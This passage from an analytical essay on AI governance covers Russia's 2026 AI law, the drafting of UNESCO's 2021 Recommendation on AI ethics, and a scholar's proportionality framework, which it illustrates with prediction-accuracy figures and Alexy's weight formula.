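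The European Union and South Korea impose more duties. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, sets requirements for high-risk systems and bans certain practices, including some forms of social scoring, the practice that worried Karliuk in China. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, promotes the industry, as the 2008 robot law did, but also requires companies to label generative AI and manage the risks of "high-impact" systems. In Russia, users decide whether to apply labels, and model owners and large online platforms only have to make labelling possible.

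The Russian law is unusually explicit about values, though. Sovereign and national models must comply with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" and Russian legislation. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said the aim was to give Russian AI "its own color", according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). Karliuk was writing about the values of a society, but here the government decides how to test for them. That weakens the law as evidence for his thesis, though at first sight it is better evidence than any of his own examples. The test will be voluntary, as BFM.ru's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026) reported in August, but a developer that wants state support or government contracts will need to pass it.

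The details are still open. On 27 November the ministry published a package of implementing rules for public discussion, described in CNews' *Минцифры предложило правила для развития ИИ в России* (2026). Three days later, TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026) reported on a draft procedure for checking a model's values. Almost all of Russia's major AI systems are based on foreign models, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026), and Denuo names the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek among those that businesses build on. A system built on a Chinese model could therefore qualify as a Russian national model, provided it passes the test of traditional Russian values.

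## The UNESCO Recommendation and the principle of proportionality

The Recommendation that Russian officials cite alongside their own ethics code began in November 2019, when UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, asked for a global standard on the ethics of AI. In March 2020 the Director-General appointed an Ad Hoc Expert Group of 24 people from all of UNESCO's regions to draft it. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, chaired the group, according to Engineering News' *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI*. The experts worked online because of the pandemic and within about six weeks produced UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), dated 15 May.

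UNESCO then consulted the public over the summer. It received more than 800 responses online and held regional meetings and workshops with about 1,000 participants. Together, the online responses and meetings produced over 50,000 comments. The experts revised their text and issued UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) on 7 September.

UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) describes how governments then negotiated the text. Forty-eight member states sent written comments, which UNESCO's staff worked into the draft early in 2021. Delegates from 102 states met online in April and again in June. Across the two sessions, they spent more than 40 hours on over 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs. They produced UNESCO's *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), and the General Conference adopted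 the Recommendation on 23 November 2021.

### Legal force and application

UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), a background paper for the experts, explains that states are invited to apply the norms in a UNESCO recommendation but don't ratify them. Governments generally report every four years on what they have done. During the negotiations, Russia proposed adding that states would apply the text "on a voluntary basis". Several delegations thought this was already clear, but they accepted it. The addition helped delegates who wanted firm language about the role of businesses, because they could then point out that nothing in the text was compulsory anyway.

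UNESCO promised governments two tools: a readiness assessment of how well a country's laws, institutions and technical capacity prepare it to apply the Recommendation, and an ethical impact assessment of particular AI systems. Two years after the Recommendation was adopted, UNESCO was still piloting both tools (UNESCO, 2023). By 2024 it had a network of experts who used them to advise governments on request, according to ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024).

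On the usual four-year cycle, the first national reports would have been due around 2025. It is unclear how many governments had changed a law or abandoned an AI system by the end of 2026 because of the Recommendation. A readiness assessment is weak evidence of either, since a government can complete one and then do nothing.

### Karliuk's connection with UNESCO

The evidence connecting Karliuk to UNESCO is the notice in *Proportionality principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* that his opinions "do not necessarily represent the view of UNESCO". Authors usually add such a notice when they work, or recently worked, for an organisation. He may have been an employee or a consultant, but the notice gives no post, dates or duties. It doesn't show that he belonged to the expert group or drafted anything.

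The May and September drafts name no individual authors. The September draft credits UNESCO's Assistant Director-General for Social and Human Sciences and its Bioethics and Ethics of Science Section with supporting the experts, but does not list the section's staff.

Two similarities between UNESCO's background paper of April 2020 and Karliuk's own work are more suggestive, and would be easy to explain if he had helped to write the paper. One of its sentences, about uncertainty over which ethical principles should take priority and how to resolve conflicts between them, reappears almost word for word in the abstract of his commentary. The paper also uses the Whanganui River as an example, as Karliuk had in his 2018 essay.

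But a well-known 2019 survey of AI ethics guidelines, by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, contains nearly the same sentence. Karliuk cites the survey, so he and UNESCO's staff could each have borrowed from it. The river is also a common example among lawyers who write about legal personality. This evidence is not enough to credit Karliuk with a sentence of the background paper, let alone a clause of the Recommendation, which had gone through 24 experts and 102 governments.

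### How the wording on proportionality changed

Proportionality requires that a measure suit a legitimate aim and harm other interests no more than the aim justifies. All versions of the Recommendation include it as a principle, with a list of conditions for choosing an AI method, such as machine learning or a system of hand-written rules. The conditions became stricter between May 2020 and June 2021, and the General Conference adopted the June version unchanged.

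| | May 2020 | September 2020 | June 2021 and adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice that needs justifying | Which AI method to use | Which AI method to use | Whether to use AI, and which method |
| Relation to the aim | "Desirable and proportional" to a given aim | "Desirable and proportional" to a legitimate aim | "Appropriate and proportional" to a legitimate aim |
| Effect on the document's basic values | No "excessive negative infringement" | No "negative infringement" | No infringement, and no violation or abuse of human rights |
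| Context and evidence | Appropriate to the context | Also rigorous scientific foundations | Same as September |
| Decisions reserved for humans | None in this principle | Life-and-death decisions | Also decisions that are hard or impossible to reverse |
| Uses to avoid | None in this principle | None in this principle | Social scoring and mass surveillance |

Under the May draft, a method could do some damage to the document's values as long as the damage wasn't "excessive", so someone had to weigh the damage against the benefit. Without that word, a method may do no damage at all. Read literally, this is stricter than any ordinary proportionality test, and hardly any system could pass. For example, the environment is one of the values, and every large model uses electricity.

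Governments presumably didn't intend that, because elsewhere in the Recommendation they allowed for balancing: states may limit human rights if the limit has a lawful basis and is reasonable, necessary and proportionate. Human rights lawyers don't count such a limit as a violation. For example, a hospital that shares patient records to trace an epidemic restricts privacy but doesn't necessarily violate it.

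The condition about whether to use AI at all was less new than it appears in the table. In May 2020 the experts already wanted public authorities to assess whether AI was appropriate in a given area before looking for a method. In 2021 governments moved the idea into the general principle, where it also covers companies. They also kept the separate duty of public authorities and added that a state should prohibit uses that would violate its human rights obligations.

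The delegates couldn't agree at first on the paragraph that limits AI to what is necessary for a legitimate aim. They left it in square brackets, which usually mark disputed text, in April and then withdrew their amendments in June. UNESCO's rapporteur didn't record what they had wanted to change.

They also improved the passage on conflicts between principles. In September 2020 the experts had written of "inevitable trade-offs" but wanted people to make them without compromising any other principle. That is impossible, because a trade-off means giving something up. The adopted text refers more cautiously to possible "tensions" and calls for assessing them in context, taking proportionality into account.

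One such conflict came up in the negotiations. Delegates wanted to keep a sentence saying that transparency may require developers to share code or datasets where human rights are seriously threatened. Singapore objected that the sentence didn't specify the recipients, and so might infringe privacy and intellectual property and weaken cybersecurity. The sentence stayed, and anyone who applies it has to settle the conflict case by case.

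### Legal personality for AI systems

Under the Recommendation, ultimate responsibility must always lie with natural or legal persons, and states should not give AI systems legal personality. Karliuk's 2018 essay had left this question open. The experts had included both points in their May 2020 draft, so neither was a late compromise among governments.

Without the ban, the first point would have no effect, because a rule that only "natural or legal persons" can be responsible would allow a robot to be responsible as soon as a parliament made it a legal person. The Recommendation also closes this gap elsewhere by requiring that responsibility always be attributable to people or to "existing legal entities".

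UNESCO's rapporteur recorded a strong consensus for the ban, which delegates saw as a way to uphold human oversight. Japan commented that governments shouldn't rule out further discussion, because there was no international consensus and the question might matter later. The text is soft law, so a state could create electronic persons without breaking a treaty.

The Recommendation isn't evidence of what Karliuk thought after writing the essay. He may have agreed with the ban or with Japan, and the abstract of his commentary doesn't mention legal personality.

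### The proportionality commentary

Karliuk begins the commentary's abstract by pointing out that the principles in lists of AI ethics conflict with one another and that the lists don't rank them. Suppose a hospital's program for detecting skin cancer works badly on dark skin. Fairness is a reason to collect many more photographs of dark-skinned patients, but privacy is a reason not to. If a list includes both principles without ranking them, the hospital can't use it to decide what to do.

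He adds that the dominant AI methods harm third parties, in particular through their effect on the environment. His references include research on the energy used to train language models, on learning from very few examples, and on training with less precise numbers, which takes less computing, presumably to show that methods needing fewer resources exist. The experts' September 2020 draft similarly calls on states to ensure that developers, "in line with the principle of proportionality", favour methods that use less data and energy.

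Karliuk proposes a framework of three tests: necessity, desirability and suitability. A method that passes them is justified, and he suggests the same reasoning can extend to whether to use an AI system for a purpose at all. He also argues that the conflict between principles is, at least sometimes, a false dichotomy. The hospital might ask patients for consent, or train the program inside the clinics so that no photograph leaves them. If either works, the hospital can have both fairness and privacy.

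Lawyers will recognise much of this. ForHumanity's *BOK Proportionality Study* (2025) describes proportionality in law as a safeguard against excessive use of public authority, especially where the state may limit a right for an important public interest. Courts in Germany and the European Union developed a sequence of questions for such cases, which many other courts have borrowed. If a city closes its centre to cars at night so that residents can sleep, a judge would ask:

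1. Does the city have a legitimate aim?
2. Is the closure suitable, meaning that it actually reduces the noise?
3. Is it necessary, or would a lower speed limit work equally well and restrict drivers less?
4. Do the residents' gains justify what drivers lose, such as nurses who finish work at two in the morning?

Karliuk's framework shares the terms suitability and necessity with the usual legal sequence. Desirability isn't part of that sequence, and the abstract doesn't define it. It may be his name for the final balancing, or a question about whether the aim is worth pursuing. Courts use proportionality to check public authorities that have restricted somebody's rights, whereas Karliuk applies it to the choice of a technology, which may waste a lot of electricity without restricting anyone's rights.

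The experts also used "desirable" in both 2020 drafts, but governments had replaced it with "appropriate" by June 2021. Karliuk's wording is therefore closer to the drafts than to the adopted text, even though he cites the adopted text. This doesn't show that he helped write the drafts, because UNESCO had released the May 2020 draft for public consultation.

Karliuk states in a note that he is not interpreting the Recommendation's principle of "Proportionality and Do No Harm". He sets "do no harm" aside as a separate idea, though he accepts that it can help balance competing principles. His three tests are therefore not an official guide to UNESCO's conditions.

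### A test case with numbers

Karliuk cites a news report by Karen Hao in *MIT Technology Review* on the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition whose results appeared in 2020. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues gave researchers data on 4,242 American families, with almost 13,000 variables covering each child's life from birth to age nine. The 160 teams had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The best entries, many of which used complex machine learning, were only slightly more accurate than a simple statistical model with four variables.

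They were also poor in absolute terms. The organisers measured accuracy with a score called R²:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the model ÷ squared error of guessing the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than guessing the average for every family scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At a score of 0.2, the squared error is still 80% of what it would be from guessing the average. The square root of 0.8 is about 0.89, so the typical error shrinks by only 11%. If guessing the average missed a child's grades by 0.70 points, the best model would miss by about 0.63. For eviction, the typical error shrinks by less than 3%.

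Karliuk's abstract doesn't discuss the challenge, and the following example of how his tests apply is not his. A welfare office might want to find families at risk of eviction and help them before they lose their homes. The aim is clearly desirable. A complex model is barely suitable, because with an improvement of under 3%, the office would still visit many families who were never in danger and miss many who were.

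In law, a measure fails the necessity test only if a gentler alternative would be equally effective. A model with four variables does almost as well as the complex model and needs far less information about each family, but it is slightly less accurate. A strict judge would therefore let the complex model pass and ask in the final balancing whether the small gain in accuracy justified collecting thousands of facts about a family's private life. Most people would probably say no, but that is a value judgement, which can't be settled by comparing accuracy scores.

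The tests also raise the question of whether to use AI at all. The office could write to every tenant who falls two months behind with the rent, without predicting a child's life from birth. The 2020 scores show why an office should try the simple model first, although newer methods might make better predictions from the same data.

### Who does the balancing

Critics of proportionality object that balancing needs a common measure, and that privacy and housing don't have one. The American judge Antonin Scalia compared balancing to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". Karliuk knew of the debate, since he cites the legal theorist Kai Möller's reply to Francisco Urbina, a critic of balancing.

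He also cites Robert Alexy, a German legal theorist who tried to give balancing a structure. Alexy rates an interference with a right as light, moderate or serious, with the values 1, 2 and 4, and rates the importance of the competing aim in the same way. He multiplies each rating by the reliability of the evidence, which can be 1, ½ or ¼. If both principles matter equally in the abstract, the formula is:

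weight of the right = (interference × reliability) ÷ (importance of the aim × reliability)

For the welfare office, the intrusion into privacy might be moderate and certain, which gives 2 × 1 = 2. Preventing an eviction is very important, but the evidence that the complex model would help is weak, which gives 4 × ¼ = 1. The ratio is 2, and anything above 1 favours the right, so the office should not use the model. If an official considers the intrusion light, the ratio is 1, a tie, and Alexy leaves ties to the legislature. The formula doesn't determine whether the intrusion is light or moderate, but the official has to state her assumptions to use it, which lets others dispute them.

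The lack of a common measure is less damaging to Karliuk's proposal than it looks, because much of a proportionality test comes before any balancing. Whether a model predicts evictions, and whether a simpler one does so equally well, are largely factual questions. If a conflict between principles turns out to be a false dichotomy, nobody has to weigh them. People also often make rough comparisons between unlike things, and can see without a precise scale that a tiny gain in accuracy isn't worth a large intrusion.

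The question of who has the authority to balance interests is harder. When a court does so, it hears both sides and gives reasons, the loser can often appeal, and the judgment binds everyone involved. In the background paper of April 2020, UNESCO's staff asked the experts to consider how to resolve conflicting interpretations of contested concepts and what would happen if nobody applied the recommendations. The adopted text mostly offers procedures, including consultation with the people affected, impact assessments, independent ethics officers, and oversight bodies for sensitive fields such as welfare and policing.

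These procedures may improve a decision, but public authorities would often assess their own systems. A welfare office that has already paid for the complex model has a reason to rate the intrusion as minor. The firm prohibitions partly avoid this problem because they require no balancing, although a government can still deny that its cameras amount to mass surveillance. The Recommendation, which is addressed to more than 190 countries, has no court to settle such a dispute.

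A parliament could supply the missing authority by writing the tests into a statute and giving a regulator or a court the power to apply them. The welfare office would then have to show the regulator or court that the four-variable model wasn't good enough before it bought the complex one.
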